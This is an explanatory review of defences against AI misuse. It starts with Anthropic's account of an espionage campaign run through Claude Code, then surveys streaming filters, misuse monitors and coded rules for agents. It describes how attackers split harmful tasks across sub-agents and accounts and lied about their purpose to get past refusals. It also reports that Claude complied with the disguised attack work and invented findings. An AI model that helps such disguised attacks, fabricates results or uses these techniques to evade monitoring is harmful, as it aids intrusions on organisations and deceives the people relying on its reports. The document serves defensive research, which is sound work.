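In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

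The attackers had built their own orchestration framework around Claude. It assigned small technical tasks to Claude sub-agents, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also falsely told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

Either the missing context or the false claim could explain why Claude complied, and Anthropic's account does not separate the two. The OS-Blind experiments showed that subtasks can hide a danger that a model would recognise from the user's full request. But Claude also acted as the orchestrator that divided up the attacks, and it presumably knew more of the plan in that role, so the false claim was probably more important there, as it was in the Talos logs.

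Claude's trained refusals failed to stop the campaign. Monitoring over time eventually detected the attack from its sustained activity, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic doesn't say how long detection took, how many requests Claude refused, or whether any classifier flagged individual requests.

Telling sub-agents the user's purpose, or stopping when one refuses, would not have helped here, because the attackers controlled the orchestrator. But Anthropic could monitor whole accounts, which can reveal signs that no single prompt contains. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second, far faster than a person could type. Speed alone is weak evidence, though, because plenty of legitimate software sends requests that quickly.

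Guru and colleagues found that the group had used 30 attack techniques, fewer than several accounts they rated as low risk, so counting techniques would not have singled it out either. The group stood out because its software linked the techniques into an attack that ran largely by itself. Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect this.

Cisco Talos found a similar design in a toolkit called Hephaestus, which attackers used mainly against organisations in Southeast Asia. The toolkit divided each campaign among more than a dozen kinds of agent, none of which was given the whole objective. Talos saw little or no sign that any model had objected. These findings are useful outside support for Anthropic's, although Talos also had only the files it could recover.

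Claude hindered the attackers by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. This was a defect rather than a safeguard, and it may become less common as models improve.

Anthropic published no prompts or technical traces from the campaign, so outsiders can't check its description of events or the estimate of 80% to 90%. The company banned the accounts over ten days, expanded its detection and began work on an early warning system for autonomous attacks.

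By September 2026, every class of attacker that Anthropic had investigated, including individuals working alone, was using the same approach. Anthropic also reports that none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos, except for one case of illicit distillation (training another model on their outputs). Anthropic points to those models' safeguards, which may well be part of the reason. But the cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and Anthropic published Fable 5's system card only in June, so attackers had little time to use the model. Any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect would also be missing from the report.

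### What companies detect and publish

Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". The cases therefore don't show what most misuse looks like or how much of it a product stops.

Larger collections have a similar problem. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those they had enough detail about. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

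It is possible to calculate how much better the detection would have to be to explain all of it. Let $h$ be the true share of malicious accounts that are medium risk or higher. Let $k$ be how many times likelier such an account is than a low-risk one to end up in the dataset. The share $s$ that appears in the dataset then satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = k\,\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

If $h$ stayed the same all year, $k$ must have grown by a factor of

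$$\frac{0.561/0.439}{0.335/0.665} \approx 2.5.$$

That would be a large change in six months, so some of the rise is probably real. But $k$ also depends on which accounts Anthropic investigated closely enough to include, and only the company could estimate that effect.

Commercial interests also affect what gets published. A security company can win customers by showing that AI products are easy to attack. An AI developer can show its vigilance by describing an attack it stopped, and the accounts from Microsoft and Anthropic both end with the company taking action. An attack that nobody notices goes unreported, and a company may keep quiet about one that embarrasses it.

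A company could safely disclose more than Microsoft and Anthropic did while still withholding details that could help the next attacker, such as exactly which check failed. It could state whether any check flagged the activity before the harm occurred, whether the software acted on that warning, and how long detection took. It could also give the number of similar attempts that its checks blocked, which is needed to calculate an attack success rate for real attackers.

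## Tests of filters that read unfinished answers or whole conversations

In the espionage campaign, each task looked legitimate on its own, so a filter that read one task at a time had little to detect. A filter that reads more text is more likely to recognise harm, but waiting for that text usually delays the answer to the user. Some researchers have tried to shorten the delay by training filters to judge unfinished answers. Others have built monitors that follow a whole conversation or compare several accounts.

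### How a streaming filter decides to stop

Most filters are trained on complete texts and can do badly on fragments. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on complete answers and had it judge other answers word by word. It wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless ones. They trained another model of the same size for unfinished text, and it wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 2.8% of the harmful ones.

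This second model, which they call a streaming content monitor, runs alongside the main model. Each time the main model writes a token, the monitor uses the user's prompt and the answer so far to estimate whether the token is part of a harmful answer. Once the monitor has marked $k$ tokens as harmful, the software ends the answer.

Stopping at the first marked token would risk stopping harmless answers, because the monitor has many chances to make a mistake in a long answer. If it wrongly marked one harmless token in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would stop about 39% of harmless 500-token answers.

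Raising $k$ reduces false alarms but lets more harmful answers through. Between the lowest and highest values that Li and colleagues tested, the share of correct stops rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from 99% to 91%. Given the mix of answers in their data, the false positive rate must have fallen from about 15% to 1.5%. They suggest a low $k$ for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

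A filter trained on complete texts can also check an unfinished answer by rereading it after each new chunk, but this takes much more computing. If the answer has $m$ chunks, the filter reads $(m+1)/2$ times as much text as in a single pass. For an answer of about 2,000 tokens in chunks of 32, that is 32 times as much, unless the software saves and reuses the filter's earlier calculations.

### Labels for unfinished text

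A streaming filter needs training data that shows where in an answer the harm begins. Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and answers. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. The researchers then marked every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as a harmful word. This method takes little effort but is crude, since even "water" counts as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence.

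The monitor read 18% of a harmful answer on average before stopping it, and it was almost as accurate as the best filter that read complete answers. The prompts may have made early detection easier, because 99% of harmful answers in FineHarm follow a harmful prompt, compared with 37% of harmless ones. Many of the harmless answers to harmful prompts are presumably refusals, which a filter can often recognise from the first few words.

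Qwen3Guard, one of the best filters in BELLS-O, also has a streaming version. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a more elaborate way of labelling its training data. They cut off each harmful answer after every token and had several language models continue it. They marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model also classified the text so far as unsafe. In use, the filter flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row. On standard datasets, it scored about two points lower than the version that reads complete text.

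In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a filter called StreamGuard to predict harm before it appears. It learns from the average harmfulness of 16 possible continuations, so it can give bomb-making instructions a high score before they include anything dangerous.

On 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% by the end of that sentence and missed 4.9% altogether. The streaming Qwen3Guard stopped 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. Their false positive rates were 4.5% and 4.6% on harmless answers that share vocabulary with harmful requests. Prediction therefore seems to have helped StreamGuard catch about 24 more harmful answers without extra false alarms. However, StreamGuard was trained on scores from a version of Qwen3Guard, so it may miss some of the same harmful answers.

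The 813 answers are a weak test of timing because the first harmful sentence was the opening sentence in 91% of them. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard's first flag was in the right sentence for 86% of answers, but a filter that stopped every answer in its opening sentence would have scored 91%. On another set of answers that included the model's reasoning, Qwen3Guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in only 67% of them.

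### Results on other datasets

Li and colleagues tested their monitor only on answers they had set aside from FineHarm, so its success might depend on features of that dataset. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three other datasets. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught, had been 97 on FineHarm's harmful answers but averaged 74.5 on the new datasets.

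The monitor accounts for only part of that drop. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged only 77.7 on the same datasets, even though it read the complete answers. Datasets use different definitions of harmful content, so a filter can lose points because its policy differs from a dataset's. The retest is good evidence that the original score was too high, but it doesn't show that reading partial answers caused most of the errors.

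Fang and colleagues also had people mark where harm began in 300 answers. Both Li's monitor and the streaming Qwen3Guard tended to stop before that point, which the researchers attribute to the filters reacting to individual words. Li's method of labelling words could plausibly encourage this. Stopping a harmful answer early does no damage in itself, but the same opening might lead to a harmless answer, and only tests on harmless answers can show how often a filter wrongly stops one.

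Their own system, NExT-Guard, reads the internal signals of a filter trained on complete text and needs no labels for individual words. It averaged 84.3 on the three datasets. Its lead over the streaming Qwen3Guard came entirely from Safe-RLHF, where it scored 88.8 against 61.7. It did slightly better on one of the other two datasets and slightly worse on the other.

### Holding back one sentence

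*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead of single tokens. While the main model writes one sentence, the filter checks the text up to the end of the previous one, and the user sees only what has passed. If a sentence has 25 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second, this delays the answer by about half a second, as long as the filter keeps up. Unlike the asynchronous settings that some products offer, SentGuard never shows text before checking it.

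Across five datasets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within their first two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.4% of harmless ones. On the four datasets that weren't the researchers' own, it caught an average of 91% within two sentences, compared with 78% for the streaming Qwen3Guard, and both had false positive rates of about 8%. False positive rates varied widely by dataset, from 3.8% to 15.3% for Qwen3Guard.

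A false positive rate of 8% would be too high for many products. The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because some of the harmless answers were chosen to be difficult, but none of these five research teams reports a test on live traffic. Anthropic reports one for its Constitutional Classifiers, which refused a far smaller share but cover a much narrower range of harm.

A false alarm also does less damage if the product can recover from it. Zhao and colleagues tried a system that, when Qwen3Guard flags an answer, goes back to an earlier point in it and has the model write a safer continuation. On prompts that included 2,000 harmful ones, the share of safe answers rose from 48% to 86% according to one automated grader, and from 65% to 96% according to another. Users would have waited an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

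### Monitors that follow a conversation

An attacker can also split a harmful task into several requests within one conversation. To defend against this, a monitor can score each message separately and keep a running total, but this helps little if every message looks harmless on its own. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that one such monitor flagged 12% of conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak and 15% of the others.

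In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight sequential monitor, a language model that rereads all the requests so far whenever a new one arrives and judges them as a whole. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared this approach with several others. They had the model Gemma 4 play an agent carrying out 582 harmful tasks, which Chen and colleagues had split into three to thirteen requests each, and 583 harmless sequences. They also built 2,828 transcripts containing prompt injections, which the agent obeyed in about two-thirds of the transcripts and ignored in the rest.

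A monitor gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10 after each message it checked. The researchers set the thresholds so that monitors flagged at most 10% of harmless transcripts. A flag counted as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the action that completed the harmful goal.

| What the monitor judged | Split tasks flagged | Flagged in time | Injections flagged | Flagged in time |
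|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| All messages, for what the requests add up to | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the 10% limit | – |
| The agent's latest action, given all messages | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes that a model had extracted from the messages | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Reading the whole conversation raised detection of split tasks from 78% to about 95%. The monitor that judged the requests failed on injections because the same malicious instruction appears in the transcript whether or not the agent follows it. A company that wants to know about every attempted injection might not mind this, but a system that blocks whatever its monitor flags would stop agents that had behaved correctly.

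The low timeliness figures understate how useful the flags were. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, and many fell on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step, where blocking the request would have worked. Counting flags up to four messages early as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points. The point where harm begins is also uncertain. Language models chose it for the split tasks, and when two of them labelled the same 40 transcripts, they picked the same message in only 27.

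The 10% limit is a more serious problem, because flagging one harmless conversation in ten would be too much for most products. The researchers also used the test data to choose the thresholds for timeliness. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the timely share for split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

Monitors were also poor at recognising refusals. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at its first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. Cutting off such a conversation achieves little, because the agent has already declined. The flag could still help a company notice a user who keeps trying, but it also leaves people reviewing conversations in which nothing harmful happened.

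Chen and colleagues had found that split tasks were harder to recognise when harmless requests separated the harmful ones, so Pramod and colleagues inserted harmless requests into about half of the gaps in a second set of 582 transcripts. Giving the monitor more history does not necessarily solve this problem. Pramod and colleagues cite one study in which monitors often did better with less information, and another in which only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicious behaviour caught an agent spreading a hidden task over several code changes. Extracting the suspicious passages first should help because it leaves out most of the harmless requests, but it takes two model calls for every message from the agent.

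Long conversations require more computation, just as long answers do for a filter that rereads them. Over 40 messages, the monitor reads about 20 times as much text as it would if it read each message once.

### Requests spread over several accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that can link requests from different accounts, which a monitor that follows one conversation cannot do. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from any account. If a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. About 99% of requests never reach this last step, so they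 are hardly delayed.

The researchers hid 50 cyberattack tasks, each split among several accounts, in simulated traffic that was mostly coding sessions. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of the attacks while refusing 1.5% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. The difference is only about five of the 50 attacks, although the researchers repeated the test with different harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, but a single refusal might only delay a persistent attacker.

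Six red teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and groupings. They found ways to keep related requests out of the same group, and Brown and colleagues changed the design in response. The exercise also showed that the monitor could help against ordinary jailbreaks. People attempting jailbreaks reused variants of the same prompt, even after switching accounts, so the monitor flagged them more often as examples accumulated.

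Anthropic uncovered the espionage campaign by linking evidence across sessions in a real product, but it has not published how often this method misses an attack or wrongly flags a customer. Brown and colleagues' figures come from simulated traffic, and the new monitor's advantage shrank as they added more harmless conversations. A large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

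*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why some attacks of this kind may be impossible to detect from the requests alone. Suppose three accounts each ask for a different part of a harmful task, and each part also has innocent uses. The accounts might belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers. If the requests and account details are identical in both cases, any monitor must treat the two cases the same way, however much computing power it has.

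New accounts might still stand out if most innocent users who ask for these parts have established accounts. Sun and colleagues prove that this no longer helps the defender when attackers can retry and learn which requests get blocked. In their experiments, none of ten defences reliably stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of harmless requests for the same parts and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones.

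This result is less encouraging than Brown and colleagues' partly because the harmless traffic was different. Sun and colleagues included 11,393 harmless requests for exactly the parts that the attackers needed, whereas most of Brown and colleagues' harmless conversations were ordinary coding work. Real traffic probably falls between the two. A monitor can learn something from a group of requests for unusual parts, because few people ask for them, but almost nothing from a request to parse a file.

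Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities more reliably or making new accounts costly. Either would make it harder to spread a task over many accounts, but identity checks reduce privacy, and both would shut out some legitimate users.

Monitoring across accounts raises additional privacy concerns. Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor as a form of surveillance. Brown and colleagues' system also stores material from many users and shows some of it to a model judging another user's request. The system might therefore refuse a request partly because of what other people have asked. For example, a class of students working on the same security exercise could look like a coordinated attack.

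A provider could intrude less on users' privacy by storing only suspicious excerpts and deleting them after a short time, but an attacker could then wait for the deletion before sending the next request. Companies could share suspicious requests with one another to catch attackers who use several companies' products, but users' conversations would then reach firms those users had never dealt with.

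## Tests of coded rules on agents' actions

Before each of an agent's tool calls runs, ordinary code can compare it with a list of rules and either run it or refuse. Unlike the filters and monitors covered so far, this code doesn't have to work out what a text means. It doesn't read the conversation, so a persuasive jailbreak has no effect on it.

In the earlier example, an office worker asks an assistant to read a supplier's web page and email a summary to a colleague. A rule lets the email tool send only to addresses she has named. Someone has hidden an instruction on the page, and the model follows it by calling the email tool to send a contract to an outside address. Because that address isn't on the list, the code enforcing the rule blocks the email and returns an error. The model can then send the summary to the colleague.

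The same rule would let the model send the colleague a summary containing forged payment details, because the rule covers only the address, not the summary's content.

### Rules on tools and their arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the worker's request into rules that list the permitted tools and arguments. The software blocks everything else. The model can propose changes to the rules as the agent works. This is useful when an agent is asked to carry out a to-do list, for example, because the tools it needs depend on what the list contains. But a hidden instruction in an email could also lead the model to propose new permissions.

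Progent therefore separates changes that widen the agent's permissions from those that don't. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that the rules $P$ allow. New rules $P'$ take effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks this condition. Any other change needs approval from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

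Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in the data an agent reads as it does 97 everyday tasks, such as paying bills and managing email. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, one of the benchmarks in the SafeAgents experiments, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The paper reports little loss of useful work on either benchmark. In a system with a coordinator and six sub-agents, Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that previously worked.

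In these tests, the software approved every request for wider permissions, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates depended partly on the attacks not misleading the model that wrote the rules. The rate on AgentDojo was higher when other models wrote the rules, but it stayed below 5%. Most of the failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced the ASB rate to zero.

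### Rules on where data came from

A list of addresses doesn't help if the worker asks the assistant to email whichever contact the supplier's page gives. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, instead tracks the source of each piece of data. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads the web page and can return a value, such as an address, but cannot call tools or change the program. The software labels each value with its source and checks it against predefined policies before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that if an attacker changes a recipient's address in a document, the software can block the email because the address came from an untrusted source. A sandbox that limits only which services an agent can reach would allow that email, a weakness noted in *Operationalizing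 CaMeL* (2025).

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says CaMeL completes about as many tasks as other agents, but independent tests found a large drop in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Progent and SecureClaw, the paper's own system, each completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026), using GPT-4o-mini, also found that no attacks succeeded and that CaMeL completed about 30% of tasks, less than half the rate without a defence. Both papers promote rival systems, so their researchers had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could, but their figures agree closely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, expects the drop to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

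The policies account for some of the loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning them on halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completed. They also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. For example, a program might change a marker from "yes" to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the marker stays "yes", and CaMeL doesn't label it secret because the program never changed it. Anyone who sees the marker then learns that the balance is high.

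Garby and colleagues built an agent on software whose tracking a computer has proved correct. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL with GPT-5.2 stopped every attack on its strictest setting but let 23.1% through on its normal setting.

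### Rules on combinations of actions

An agent may need to read confidential files for one part of a job and send outside email for another. Each action is acceptable alone, but together they can leak the files. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that records the agent's actions in a session and blocks forbidden combinations.

The system also limits what an orchestrator can delegate. Let $A$ be the set of permitted actions and $X$ the set of forbidden combinations. A sub-agent receives

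$$A_{\text{parent}} \cap A_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{parent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}.$$

A sub-agent can do only what both its parent and its own role allow, and it inherits every prohibition. Even an orchestrator that an attacker has manipulated cannot give a sub-agent more permissions than the orchestrator has.

Muruaga tested the rules most directly, by inserting the attacker's tool call into the agent's work so that the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted. Across 609 cases from AgentDojo, the rules cut the success rate for data theft from 75–100%, depending on the setting, to zero. They cut the rate for destructive actions, such as deleting files, from 38.6% to 4.0%, and for manipulation, such as adding calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%.

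Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's own task, and in the other four a rule was missing. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing one forbidden pair raised the success rate for data theft from zero to 39.9%. Even with the full set of rules, 60.4% of InjecAgent's direct attacks, which need only one harmful action, succeeded.

These rules also reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed under attack by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when the test simulated a person approving some of the blocked actions. Muruaga also reran Progent with handwritten rules and found no successful attacks and a similar completion rate. These results support Progent's central claim, though Muruaga has not tested either system in a real product.

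### Filters combined with code checks

LlamaFirewall, from Meta, contains both filters and coded rules, but its main result comes only from the filters. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report in *LlamaFirewall* that the filters cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%. The filters were PromptGuard 2, the successor to Prompt Guard, and AlignmentCheck, a larger model that judges whether an agent's latest action still serves the user's goal. Both can be fooled in ways that a fixed rule cannot. The researchers also ran the filters on stored records of earlier runs, so the agents couldn't try another approach after a block and the attackers couldn't adapt.

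CodeShield, the part with coded rules, scans code written by an agent for known security flaws. Meta supplies the rules, and developers can add their own. In a separate test on hand-labelled code, 96% of its warnings were correct and it found 79% of the insecure samples. The paper gives no figure for how many attacks on agents CodeShield would stop.

### Adaptive attacks and open-ended tasks

Coded rules have held up better than classifiers against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to keep rewriting injections, telling it only which attempts had worked. Five of the ten defences tested stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but of those five, only Progent also held off the rewritten ones. Rewriting raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, the best injection detector in BELLS-O, from zero to 28.0%.

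Attacks worked best when the user's request was vague. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, a rule writer has almost nothing to base a limit on. Ma and colleagues note that people often leave such details to the agent.

Vague or changing tasks also cause coded rules to block useful work. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes, according to Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*. They wrote 60 longer tasks that all do. A shopping site might, for example, ask the agent to log in before it can pay. The agent has to follow that instruction while ignoring a malicious one elsewhere on the page. The results with GPT-4o were:

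| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 27.2% | 60.0% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because the agent completed no tasks, and an agent that can't complete tasks can't carry out an attacker's instructions either. CaMeL fixes its program at the start, before it has seen what the task requires. Progent can change its rules, but the number of completed tasks still fell from 32 to 4. Li and colleagues found that Progent assigned permissions poorly when there were many tools, and that over a long task it eventually blocked nearly all the useful ones. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 15 tasks under Progent, so the loss depends partly on the model.

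DRIFT, which also plans in advance but can revise its limits, let agents complete more tasks than Progent or CaMeL did, but they still failed almost half of the tasks that the unprotected agent completed. Some of the same researchers developed DRIFT. The agents had instructions not to ask users for confirmation, so the test doesn't show how well these systems work when a person can approve exceptions.

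### When the user is the attacker

Most of these tests assume an honest user and a hostile third party, so they provide less evidence about jailbreaks. Progent writes its rules from the user's request, which its designers assume is harmless. A malicious user could ask for a harmful action and get rules that allow it. CaMeL likewise treats the user's request as trusted when it writes the program.

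Rules that the developer or employer sets in advance carry over better to harmful requests from users. Progent supports fixed rules that take priority over those it generates for a task. If a company forbids its assistant to email customer records outside the company, the rule applies whether the request comes from an employee or from a hidden instruction in a web page.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, tested rules of this kind against risky requests from the user. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. (That particular response would not stop a malicious user, but a rule can also end the task.)

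The researchers wrote their rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in each benchmark. An agent controlling a robot followed up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in some categories without the rules, and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Given RedCode's 750 requests to run harmful code, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The paper's claimed catch rate of over 90% fits these counts only if two categories are excluded, in which the code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. Without them, the rules missed 31 of 364 programs.

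These results are encouraging for rules against a user's harmful requests, but the paper mentions no attempts to disguise the requests or get around the rules. The researchers also knew which dangers the tests contained when they wrote the rules, whereas a product's developers would have to anticipate them.

**Rules on actions cannot detect whether a permitted text answer is harmful.** If a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the answer may require no tool call, so the rules have nothing to check. An agent permitted to email a colleague could also send that colleague a threat. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on text answers from Progent's scope, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) lists this among its main limitations. A product that can both answer questions and take actions therefore needs a filter for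 harmful text as well as rules for its tools.

The rules also have to run on software that the attacker doesn't control. They would not have stopped the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected, because the attackers ran their own orchestrator.

### Writing rules and approving exceptions

Coded rules add little delay. AgentSpec's checks took a few milliseconds, and Muruaga's usually took less than one. Writing the rules takes more effort. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Muruaga sorted 13 tools into six types of action, then wrote five forbidden pairs and three longer forbidden sequences. The number of rules depends on how many outcomes a company wants to prevent, so a new tool may need no new rule if it fits an existing type. Putting the tool in the wrong type could let a forbidden sequence through.

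Language models can do some of the rule-writing, but their rules may be too narrow or too broad. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules from examples, the rules caught 87% of risky code. Some recognised only the sensitive files that had appeared in the examples. For the robot, one rule banned all pouring to prevent spills, which would also stop it from watering a plant. The paper says the robot's rules caught 95.56% of risky cases, but it also gives 95.56% as their precision and 70.96% as their recall, so it isn't clear how many risky cases they missed.

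Human approval can correct both kinds of mistake. When a person reviewed Progent's initial rules and every request for wider permissions, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval. If an agent changed its rules five times per task, a user would get about one request every three tasks. That is far less work than approving every tool call, but because nearly all the requests would be legitimate, users might start approving them without reading.

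Shi and colleagues didn't measure how ordinary users respond to these requests, and Muruaga simulated the approvals. A malicious user would approve everything, much as one attacker in the Talos logs did. Someone other than the user, such as a manager or the company's security team, would have to approve actions that could harm other people.
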